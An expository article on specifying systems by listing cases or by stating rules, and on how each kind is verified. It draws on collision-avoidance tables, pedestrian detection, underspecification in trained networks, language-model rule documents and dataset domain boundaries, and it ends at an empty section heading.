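# Extensional and intensional specifications of learned and engineered systems, and how each is verified

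## Listing members and stating rules: two ways to specify a system

A specification states which inputs a system must handle, or what it must do with them, so that people can judge the system against it. Engineers can write one by listing cases, pairing each input with its required output, or by stating a condition that decides any case, including those nobody has thought of. Conventional software engineering mostly uses conditions. In machine learning, where a computer fits a mathematical function to data, much of the specification comes from cases, which changes both how an engineer can check the finished system and how much a successful check proves.

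In logic, the *extension* of a term is the collection of things to which it applies, and its *intension* is, roughly, the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply. The extension of "square number below 100" is {0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, 64, 81}. An intensional definition of the same set is "any number below 100 that is an integer multiplied by itself". Both definitions show that 49 belongs and 50 does not. Without the limit of 100, only the rule works, because nobody can write out an infinite list, and the dots at the end of "0, 1, 4, 9, …" leave the reader to guess the rule.

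An extensional specification lists the members of a set, and an intensional specification gives a condition for membership. Engineers who assure safety-critical systems seldom use either word; they write about implicit specifications, or about data-driven and expert-defined domains. In their settled usage, verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification captures what people want. A machine-learning component is one part of a larger system, and that part's behaviour comes from fitting to data.

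### A collision-avoidance table

Aircraft collision avoidance is an unusually clean example because the designers had a complete list of situations, with a score for each possible advisory. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid a nearby aircraft, the "intruder". *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) concerns ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the last advisory issued. The designers divided each variable into steps to form a grid. They then scored five possible advisories at every grid point using dynamic programming, which works out the long-run value of each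 action in each situation. The advisories are clear of conflict and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score there.

Even after the designers thinned the original table by a factor of 180, it had 120 million grid points and took up more than 2 GB, too much for already certified avionics. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a 2.4 MB neural network to reproduce the scores.

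With the table as the specification, verification means checking whether the network picks the table's advisory. It picked a different one at 2.02% of the grid points. Validation means checking whether the table's advice is any good. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, so the network was somewhat safer than its own specification. Julian and colleagues attribute this to behavior between grid points, where the network varies smoothly and the table jumps from one entry to the next. The advantage nearly vanished when they revised the table and replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones (1.451 against 1.472), and the smaller networks also reversed the direction of their advice a little more often. This is weak support for preferring the network, but it shows that a system can do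 badly on verification and well on a test of what people actually wanted.

### Two rules that agree so far

It is never possible to tell from a list of members alone which rule its author had in mind. In the standard example, from *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. Suppose every animal catalogued so far satisfies both descriptions or neither. If a biologist then found a creature with a heart and no kidney, only the first rule would include it, and nobody could tell from a catalogue of earlier animals, however long, which rule was intended.

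Quine was attacking the idea that some truths hold purely by virtue of meaning, but a later passage of the essay describes a problem close to the engineer's. When philosophers define a loose word more precisely, he wrote, two rival definitions may "serve interchangeably within the favored contexts but diverge elsewhere". For a machine-learning component, the favoured contexts are the cases in the training data. Two networks can give the same answers on all of them and different answers on the next input, and the data give no basis for choosing between the networks.

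Arbital's *Intension vs. extension* applies the distinction to a network that sorts cat photographs from other photographs. The intensional concept is the network itself, including its weights and its rules for passing signals forward. The extension is the set of pictures the network accepts, which will include some cat photographs, leave out others, and include some pictures of things that are not cats. A trained classifier always has a definite extension, but checking it against the training examples shows only whether it classifies those examples as its makers wanted.

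### Complete lists and pointing at examples

Giving examples is different from listing every member, though people often call both "extensional". Arbital, for instance, describes an extensional definition as pointing to examples, the way adults teach children. Armstrong's *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* separates the two. An extensional definition lists all the members, like a list of the countries in the European Union. An *ostensive* definition points at some members and leaves the learner to generalise, which is how most children learn the word "dog". Example data are a finite set of cases, usually labelled, that samples the intended extension without exhausting it, so they work like an ostensive definition.

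The type of specification affects how engineers train and test a network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used neural networks to compress the tables of two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They trained the networks on each entire table and tested them on the same table. Machine learning practitioners normally hold some data back for testing, because a good score on familiar cases is little evidence of how a network will perform on unfamiliar ones. Here there were no unfamiliar cases. The networks had a known, finite function to memorise, so overfitting, normally a fault, did no harm.

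When a system is specified by example data, something has to supply the missing cases, and Armstrong's post is about how that step goes wrong. He separates a definition from what he calls a *distinction*, a test that happens to tell members from non-members in the setting where someone learned it. For a person who has only ever seen small black dogs, and no other small black thing, "Is it small and black?" is a perfect test for dogs. Elsewhere, the same test includes black rocks and excludes white poodles. Plato's reputed definition of man as a featherless biped was also a distinction, and it was good enough for Athens until Diogenes plucked a chicken. Plato immediately added "with broad flat nails", evidently because he already knew from his stock of examples that the chicken was not a man.

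Armstrong holds that neural networks typically fail in this way on inputs unlike their training data, extending the distinction they learned when people wanted them to extend the concept. He offers no experiment for this, and his argument assumes, as he acknowledges, that a set of examples has a single natural extension. Often it may have several, and which one a learner reaches can depend on the order of the examples. Someone who starts from small black dogs and then meets wolves and Saint Bernards could reasonably include the wolves and form the category "dog-wolves". The same person, shown every kind of animal at once, would have arrived at dogs. A reader who accepted the general point found this example unconvincing, and it is a little contrived. Still, if the order can matter at all, a dataset alone does not fix a specification, which must also include the learner's method of generalising.

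Examples usually convey more than the word "pointing" suggests. Another reader noted that pointing at a dog in the street also conveys that the things around it are not dogs, and a classifier's training data normally include such negative cases. Armstrong adds that people learn new categories by building on ones they already know, so a child who already knows about animals does not need examples to learn that a dog persists from one day to the next. He suggests giving algorithms some of this knowledge as explicit statements, for instance that dogs are animate and that animate things change their pose. This would combine a rule with the examples.

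### Which inputs, and what to do with them

A specification defines which inputs a system must handle (its domain) and what the system must do with them (its behaviour). Either can be given as a list or a rule. The examples in the table below come from work on collision avoidance. Three are from the simplified turning logic that Christensen and colleagues used, and the rule for behaviour is from *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), which studies the larger ACAS Xu tables.

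| | List | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain** | The 53,792 combinations of distance, bearing and heading for which one section of the table has an entry | Distance from 0 to 56,000 ft; bearing and heading from −180° to 180° |
| **Behaviour** | The advisory stored for each of those combinations | If the intruder is 8,500 to 62,000 ft directly behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster, advise "clear of conflict" |

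The two cells in the domain row describe different sets. The rule allows every distance up to 56,000 ft, but the list contains only 32 of them, so almost every state an aircraft could be in satisfies the rule and is missing from the list. Christensen and colleagues round each state to the nearest listed one, and they state explicitly that their guarantee of correct output covers the grid. Even this complete table is therefore a set of examples from the continuous range of real encounters, and rounding generalises from them.

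People confuse the two questions partly because a labelled dataset covers both, with inputs that sample the domain and labels that give the behaviour. A rule for behaviour also covers both, since its if-clause defines a small domain. But domain faults and behaviour faults differ. Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft in the airspace broadcasts its position. If an intruder without a transmitter appears, the system is outside its domain, and correcting entries in the table would not help. A wrong turn in an encounter the table covers is a fault of behaviour. Engineers usually write the description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain, as a rule.

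Some descriptions of a domain combine a list with a rule. For example, an engineer can have a computer draw a region around a set of data points and then accept any new input that falls inside it. The region is a membership rule because it applies to inputs that were not in the data. But the computer calculated the region from listed members, so any gap or stray point in the data affects the boundary.

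### What "extensional" means to a computer scientist

Computer scientists also use "extensional" and "intensional" to describe properties of programs, but with a different meaning. The lecture notes *Fall 98, CSE 468* (1998) define extensional properties as those that concern a program's input-output relation, and intensional properties as those of the code. A program that adds 5 to a number and then doubles the result returns the same answer for every input as one that doubles the number and then adds 10. The two programs therefore share all their extensional properties, even though their code differs.

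Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the exact condition. Number all the programs, write φₘ for the function that program *m* computes, and treat a property *P* as the set of programs that have it. Then *P* is extensional if

φₘ = φₙ ⟹ (m ∈ P ⇔ n ∈ P)

for all *m* and *n*. In words, when two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Robustness to small changes of input is extensional by this test and running time is intensional.

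Boniol and colleagues rewrote the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables as binary decision diagrams, which are branching structures that test one yes-or-no condition at a time and share repeated branches. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables at every grid point, so whatever is true of the advice from one is true of the advice from the other. Their intensional properties, such as size and speed, differ greatly. A 944 MB table became a diagram of between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, partly because the diagrams keep only the winning advisory and drop the scores. The average look-up time on a desktop computer fell from 123 microseconds to less than half a microsecond.

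The two vocabularies are easy to confuse because a specification can be intensional in one and extensional in the other. "A small change of input must not change the output much" is an intensional specification because it is a rule, but it specifies an extensional property, one that depends on the function alone. A coding standard that lists forbidden library functions is an extensional specification because it is a list, but it governs an intensional property, how programmers write the code. Structural coverage, the share of a program's branches or a network's neurons that a set of tests exercises, is intensional only in the computer scientist's sense. The same tests would exercise different shares of the table look-up and of the decision diagram even if every output matched. Coverage is also a measure of testing, not a specification, because a coverage figure places no requirement on any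 output.

Extensional properties are the ones most users care about, but Rice's theorem limits how they can be checked. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given extensional property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version for recurrent neural networks, which process sequences of inputs. They model these networks as idealised machines with unlimited memory that may run forever, and note that the theorem leaves room for algorithms that work on restricted classes of network. A network with a fixed number of layers, checked against a finite table, is an extremely restricted case.

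### How engineers check each kind

When a specification is a complete list, an engineer can check the system against it item by item. Christensen and colleagues ran every grid point of both tables through their networks. On average, the networks gave the right advisory at 99.65% of the points for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents. The team stored the points the networks got wrong in a small look-up table, called a Safety Net, that the system consults before the network. The combination is therefore correct at every grid point by construction. This approach takes more work as the list grows. The simplified version of ACAS Xu has 53,792 points for each section of the table, while the full operating range would need around 1.2 billion at a comparable spacing.

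Averaging the results of an item-by-item comparison can also mislead. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the published ACAS Xu networks with the tables and reported two groups of states separately. Where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", the networks matched it at 92% to 99% of the points. Where the table called for a turn, they matched it at only 57% to 70%. These figures are much worse than the 2% error of 2018. Some of the gap may come from the tables, because the five that Boniol and colleagues used hold nearly 90 million states each, while the 2018 table had 120 million in all. That difference would not easily explain the contrast between the two groups. Because most encounters need no manoeuvre, an overall average would have hidden the lower agreement in those that do.

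When the list is only a sample, or there are too many inputs to enumerate, the engineer runs the system on a set of cases and estimates how often it fails on similar cases. The simulated encounters of 2018 were a check of this kind, and Julian and colleagues acknowledged that no number of simulations would guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

A rule covers all its cases at once, so checking completely that a system follows it takes a proof. The usual method is to search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the rule's conditions but produces a forbidden output, using a procedure guaranteed to find one if it exists. Short of a proof, the engineer can derive tests from the rule, for instance at 0 ft, at 56,000 ft and just beyond. A single failed test shows that the system breaks the rule, but passing every test doesn't show that it follows the rule on untested inputs.

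Boniol and colleagues ran such proofs on their decision diagrams, using ten rules that earlier researchers had written for the ACAS Xu networks. Four of the ten were false for at least one of the five tables, and the counterexamples were real entries. This does not contradict the earlier proofs outright, because they covered only some of the networks. But the listed entries and the rules conflict over what the aircraft should do, and a network that copied the tables perfectly would break some of the rules. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the rules should count as the ground truth. More verification could not settle this, because both are specifications and the question is which one captures what people want.

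## Example data as a specification of behaviour

Engineers use labelled examples to specify behaviour when they have neither a complete list of inputs and correct outputs nor a complete rule. Pedestrian detection is one such case, because there are far too many possible camera images to list and no one has written a rule that picks out the ones containing a pedestrian. The designers of ACAS Xu could fill in a table because seven numbers describe an encounter and they could calculate which advisory works best in each.

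Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, examined which requirements in the software part of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, still make sense for a trained component. The standard assumes a complete written set of safety requirements. Without a specification, only about half of its recommended verification methods and half of its testing methods still apply, even if people can read the component's inner workings. Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a substitute because it is finite and may be unrepresentative, while a specification covers cases nobody has collected. Training does not count as verification either, since a network fits its training examples by construction, as far as its structure and the learning algorithm allow.

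The first recommendation is to avoid machine learning wherever a rule is enough. No complete rule exists for "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but one can be written for "detect all obstacles within 10 metres", and ordinary software with radar or laser sensors can carry it out. This stricter requirement is enough if the car only needs to avoid hitting things. It is inadequate when the car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a person.

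### Why nobody can simply write the rule

Suppose an engineer defines a pedestrian as a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected. This definition leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a lamp post. A more fundamental problem is that a computer must first find the body parts in an image, and people cannot completely define those in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*.

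One suggestion is to write the rule in a form closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure that a computer can match against pixels and a person can still understand. This helps, but developers fit such models partly to examples, so the specification still depends partly on example data.

A dictionary definition can have the same gap as a set of examples. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, point out that WordNet, a widely used lexical database, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which excludes wheelchair users. They also cite an inspection of a common pedestrian dataset that found no wheelchair users in it. Comparing the definition with the dataset would therefore not have exposed the gap.

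In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) studied a network that suggests manoeuvres to a car on a motorway. They described its specification as a combination of data, which show what output each input should produce, and conventional rules such as traffic law. They called it an *implicit specification* because nobody has stated the knowledge held in the data. If the data are part of the specification, somebody has to validate them as they would a written requirement. For the motorway network, that meant making sure that the training data contained no risky driving.

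Examples can also fail to convey the purpose behind a requirement. In *The importance of intent* (University of York, 2019), Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gives the example of an aircraft whose thrust reversers should be available only on the ground. Engineers might fit a switch to each main undercarriage leg and report "on ground" when both switches detect weight. The requirement must still hold when a switch is broken, so they also accept weight on one switch together with a wheel that is turning fast enough. But the wheels may slide without turning on a wet runway, and the aircraft may land on one leg in a crosswind.

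Somebody found each of these difficulties by asking what the requirement was for. A recording of a thousand ordinary landings would show two closed switches and two spinning wheels every time, so a network could learn either rule from it. Ashmore advises listing the cases the intent covers, then asking how the training data represent each one and how verification deals with it. He admits the answers may be uncomfortable, because some data, such as recordings of particular system failures, are difficult or unethical to collect.

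### Rules for part of the behaviour

An engineer who cannot write the whole rule can often write some of it. Salay and Czarnecki define a *partial specification* as a constraint that every input-output pair must satisfy, but which may leave more than one output open for some inputs. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each input. For a pedestrian detector they describe several kinds of constraint:

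- **Sufficient condition.** Anything with the legs, arms, torso and head described above is a pedestrian, though not every pedestrian has them.
- **Necessary condition.** A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so anything taller is something else.
- **Invariant.** A specified change to the input must leave the output alone. If *F* is the detector and *g* moves the picture one pixel to the right, then *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every image *I*.
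- **Constraint from context.** A figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

Salay and Czarnecki say that the first two of these constraints hold only "with high likelihood", and a tall adult carrying a child on their shoulders might well break the height rule. The grounding problem also affects some constraints more than others. Any program can move an image by exactly one pixel, but checking the invariant "adding snow must not change the answer" requires a function that adds snow, and the one Salay and Czarnecki mention is itself a trained network.

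Even so, a partial specification is useful at almost every stage. It can help an engineer choose a type of network, since convolutional networks, which apply the same filter across the whole image, handle shifts in position naturally. During training, engineers can penalise outputs that break the specification. After training, they can test whether the network obeys it or try to prove that it does. In operation, the car can fall back on the height rule when the detector is unsure, and treat anything under 8 feet as a pedestrian.

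Barzamini and colleagues used partial specifications to find what was missing from their examples. They searched Google's collection of digitised books for words that often appear near "pedestrian", and filtered 1,329 terms down to 135, including "wheelchair", "blind" and "bike". They turned terms like these into simple statements, such as "a pedestrian has a wheelchair", looked for pedestrian datasets that lacked matching images, and added some. They report that this improved detection more than brute-force training did. Because the method finds associations, someone still has to decide which of the suggested cases belong. The list also included "motorist", and Barzamini and colleagues count people riding bicycles as pedestrians, which many road-safety engineers would not.

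### When the examples are complete

The grounding problem disappears when the examples cover every input. The Safety Nets of Christensen and colleagues are the clearest current case. Their two simplified systems are HCAS, for turns, and VCAS, for climbs and descents. Each system's output must match the look-up table for every state on the grid. The table is the ground truth by definition, so there is no need to ask whether a better rule underlies it.

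Each system stores the grid points that its networks get wrong, so the storage it needs depends on how many there are. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracy percentages that Christensen and colleagues report.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in all | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Correct advisories from the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
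| Wrong entries to store | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A network that is right almost 98% of the time therefore needs a store of corrections about 150 times its own size. Most of this store is overhead, because the search structure uses around 280 bytes for each VCAS entry. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a packed format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

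They compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but that table belongs to a much larger system. A fairer comparison is with a plain array that stores the advisory for each point on the same grid in one byte. That array would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net takes now. At present, the method's advantage is its guarantee, and it has not yet been shown to save memory on a full-sized table.

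The guarantee is strong. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to bound how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training inputs. For large networks, the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful. In this case the difference is zero, because the grid contains no new inputs. The network's quality also hardly matters for safety. Christensen and colleagues trained every network five times and kept the best, but a worse one would only have needed more memory.

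All of this depends on a finite input space that is small enough to search. The motorway network of Cheng and colleagues takes 84 input variables. If an engineer allowed just ten values for each, there would be 10⁸⁴ possible inputs, too many for any computer to check. Even a grey-scale image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is too small to be much use for driving, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. A labelled dataset for such a component will always be a minute sample of the possible inputs, and a store of corrections can only cover errors that someone has found.

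### What a clean test on a sample proves

With a sample, the engineer can no longer claim that the system is correct on every input, but can still put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose the true failure rate is *p*, and the system passes *n* independent tests without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. Ten thousand clean tests support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. A claim of one in a million needs about three million clean tests, and a single failure among them raises the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/*n*.

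Even a failure rate of one in a million images may not be good enough. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces a million in a little over nine hours, so a detector with that failure rate would make a mistake about once every nine hours of driving.

The calculation is sound, but it rests on assumptions that engineers often cannot meet. One is that the tests are independent. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 consecutive frames of video cover about five and a half minutes of one journey, and a detector that works on one frame will probably work on the next. The effective number of tests is therefore far below 10,000.

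Researchers can sometimes check whether repeated speakers distort their margins of error. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested speech recognition on 8,998 recordings from 6,048 speakers. When they recalculated their margins of error by resampling whole speakers instead of single recordings, the margins changed by only a few per cent, so repeated speakers were not a serious problem. They could not repeat the check on their other main test set because it does not identify its speakers.

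The tests must also come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, list the usual ways a test set falls short: it may be biased or unbalanced, or contain hardly any critical situations. A test set that was representative when engineers collected it can also stop being so as conditions change. If developers reuse a test set and adjust a network until it passes, the result is little evidence of how the network will perform on new cases.

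Sahu and Carlan's remedy is to add test cases chosen to expose weaknesses. In their case studies on recognising stop signs and finding railway track, this lowered the measured performance, as they intended. A set like this is good at finding faults, but it is no longer a random sample of what the system meets in operation, so the 3/*n* formula does not apply. Salay and Czarnecki likewise want dangerous situations to be over-represented in the data. Developers who want both to find faults and to estimate a failure rate need two test sets, or must record how they chose each case and correct for it.

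Even a random sample can miss a disastrous fault in a rare group. Suppose a detector fails on every wheelchair user but makes no other errors, and one input in 10,000 contains a wheelchair user. A random test of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of including none, in which case the detector gets a perfect score. The 3/*n* bound on the overall failure rate would still be roughly right, but every failure would affect wheelchair users.

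Finally, the labels must be correct. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The error rate was about 6% for the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 0.15% (15 of 10,000 test images) for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are among the easiest images to label.

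Because 15 of the labels in MNIST's test set are wrong, a network that read every digit correctly would appear to fail 15 times. A network that matched every label would have made 15 mistakes, and its true error rate would be at least 0.0015, five times the upper bound that 10,000 tests without a failure are supposed to support. Testing on samples can't demonstrate very low failure rates without much more accurate labels, however many samples are collected.

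### Why the same data allow different behaviour

Suppose that all of these assumptions hold. The test result then applies to inputs from the source that supplied the tests, and engineers usually want to know about other inputs too. The argument that data cannot settle the matter goes like this:

1. Many different functions fit the training data about equally well.
2. A held-out test from the same source can reject a function that often goes wrong on that source, but it cannot separate functions that do equally well there.
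3. Functions that do equally well there may behave differently on inputs that the source rarely or never produces.
4. The training data and the held-out test therefore do not fix how the finished network will behave on those inputs.

The first two premises are hard to dispute for modern networks, which often have more parameters than training examples. The third could be false in practice. Perhaps all the functions that normal training finds behave much alike on all inputs, and the troublesome ones are possible only in theory.

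D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its usual name. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference.

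Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 a day. A disease with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 fits this rate, and so does one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. In the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Analysing the early data more carefully would not help to choose between the two forecasts. D'Amour and colleagues found that their program's forecast depended on the value of *D* at which it started its search.

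They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic records in the UK Biobank. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so one variant can represent its group, and each predictor used a different selection of representatives. The predictors all did about equally well on British test subjects, but their results varied much more on a "non-British" group. Their ranks in the two tests were barely correlated (0.135).

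D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Every network trained well on those images would learn to use the ink, so engineers could not find the fault by retraining the network and comparing the results. They can detect underspecification this way because the retrained networks differ.

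Researchers have since run cleaner tests of the third premise. One, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), closely resembles Quine's example of hearts and kidneys. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every string in the million training examples satisfied both of two rules or neither. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that none closes before it opens.

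All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings such as "())(()", which have equal numbers of each bracket in an improper order. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and another rejected most of them. Networks in a third cluster accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. That rule gives wrong answers on half of the negative training examples, so these networks must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

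Example data can also leave behaviour unspecified in practical tasks such as speech recognition, not just in toy problems like brackets that are designed to be ambiguous. Ginjala and colleagues took a speech model that another team had trained on about 90,000 hours of audio and adapted it six times to the same 460 hours of recorded books. The runs started from identical weights and differed only in the random seed, which affected the order of the data and a randomising step called dropout. On held-out clean recordings from the same collection, the runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run that scored best on the book recordings scored worst on Common Voice.

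The differences between runs affected some groups more than others. In a separate test set with demographic labels, the six runs' error rates for Black speakers, the group the system served worst in every setting, spanned 4.68 points. The usual margin of error, calculated from a single run, was 1.76 points wide. A company that trained once and published that margin would have understated how much its result depended on chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes the related point that, in medical imaging, it takes more evidence to claim that one model is better than another when seeds cause this much variation.

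Cheng and colleagues had seen something similar in motorway driving, where the difference could cause a crash. They trained networks of several sizes on the same data, having checked that it never showed a car moving left into another vehicle. They then calculated the greatest leftward speed that each network could suggest with a vehicle alongside. These maximum speeds ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second, and the two extremes came from networks of nearly the same size, with 20 and 25 neurons in each layer. Not all of the networks met the safety requirement, so keeping unsafe examples out of the data had not been enough to prevent unsafe suggestions.

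### How far other choices narrow it

The best reply to the argument is that the engineer also chooses the network's structure and training method, which make some functions far more likely than others. Li and colleagues' results support this. None of their one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer ones did. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's internal numbers small, made the outcomes more consistent. No one-layer network trained with it relied on the first bracket.

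But the same results show that these choices are hard to use deliberately. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting, and networks with one or three layers towards counting. An engineer using weight decay to favour "the simpler rule" would have needed to know in advance which rule was simpler for a network of that depth. With two or three layers, the random seed could still change the result.

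More data also help if they include new kinds of examples. When Ginjala and colleagues extended the training set to 960 hours and included more difficult recordings, the seed mattered much less, though it still had some effect. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the differences between seeds, and passing over the same data three times instead of once did not reduce them. These figures come from a handful of runs on one family of models, so their exact size means little, but they fit the argument that more examples of the same kind do not help determine which function a learner acquires.

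Partial specifications are the most direct way to narrow the choice, because they constrain behaviour in cases that the data leave out. In the epidemic example, doctors can measure how long patients stay infectious, which fixes *D* and so determines β. In the motorway example, Cheng and colleagues suggest building known safety rules into training. D'Amour and colleagues also found signs that such requirements need not reduce accuracy on familiar data, as one would expect if many functions are equally accurate and some already meet the requirement.

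Another option may be to look inside the network. Li and colleagues could usually tell which networks would apply the nesting rule to new strings by studying how they processed familiar ones. Certain components tracked where a bracket closed too early. When the researchers disabled some of these components, the network followed the nesting rule more closely, so the components indicated the rule but did not cause it. This approach is promising, but so far it works on small networks where the researchers already knew the candidate rules.

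The reply refutes the strongest form of the argument, that a trained network might do anything at all on new inputs. But the dataset is still only part of the specification. The rest is whatever selects one function from those that fit the data, whether depth, weight decay, a safety rule or the seed, and usually nobody has written it down or checked it.

### Written rules and examples for language models

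Developers of large language models now publish long documents about how a model should behave, and they need training examples that match. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes one way to produce such examples from written rules. The developers show a model the relevant safety rules along with a request, and have it reason about the rules before it answers. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results. The developers then train on the best answers with the rules removed from the request, so that the model learns to recall the rules itself. Because the examples are generated from the written rules, any ambiguity in the rules can pass into the training data, where it is much harder to see.

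Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the written rules themselves in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave twelve leading models a large number of requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and the models' responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Where OpenAI's models disagreed sharply with one another, they were also much more likely to break OpenAI's published rules. On closer reading, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other or could be read in more than one way. The three models used as judges agreed only moderately about whether a given answer complied. This is another instance of the grounding problem, because someone or something has to decide what the ordinary words in a rule cover.

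## Geometric descriptions of a dataset

An engineer can also specify a domain with example data, if they have recordings from suitable conditions but no rule for what makes conditions suitable. A computer then draws a region around the recorded points, and the method it uses determines which unrecorded conditions fall inside the domain.

Chemists have used such regions for years. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a chemical, such as how strongly it builds up in living things, from numbers that describe its molecules. Under principles the OECD adopted in 2004, each model used in regulation should have a defined "applicability domain", the range of chemicals for which people can rely on its predictions. There is still no standard way to draw one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the models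 it covered, about 37%, had no explicit domain.

### Drawing a region around an L

Suppose the true domain is the square from 0 to 2 on both axes, without its upper-right unit square. This L-shaped region has an area of 3. The horizontal axis could be a car's speed and the vertical axis the rainfall. The missing corner would then represent fast driving in heavy rain. The engineer doesn't know the shape and has only points from inside it.

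The simplest region is a *bounding box*. The computer stores the lowest and highest value of each variable, and a new point belongs if every variable lies between its two limits. With plenty of data, the box around the L is the whole square, with an area of 4. It includes all of the missing corner because the computer tests each variable separately and so cannot exclude a combination of values. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) lists this as a known drawback, but boxes take little computation and are easy to explain, and chemists still use them. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* combines one with a limit on how far a chemical may lie from the centre of the training data.

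The *convex hull* is the smallest region that contains all the data and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point *x* belongs if it is a weighted average of data points:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

The boundary of the L's hull runs straight from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The hull has an area of 3.5, so it excludes half of the missing corner. It still wrongly includes (1.4, 1.4), the midpoint of (0.9, 1.9) and (1.9, 0.9), two points that do belong. Using the hull assumes that whatever lies between two acceptable conditions is acceptable. Here that would mean fairly fast driving in fairly heavy rain is fine because slow driving in very heavy rain and very fast driving in lighter rain are both fine.

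*A model-based approach towards accelerated process development* (2022) describes the same problem in the design of a chemical separation process, where a convex hull around the good operating points can include bad ones. The paper instead uses an *alpha shape*, a boundary that can bend inwards. A single number, the alpha radius, controls how tightly the boundary fits. As the radius shrinks to zero, only the data points remain, and an infinite radius gives the convex hull.

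### Radius and density

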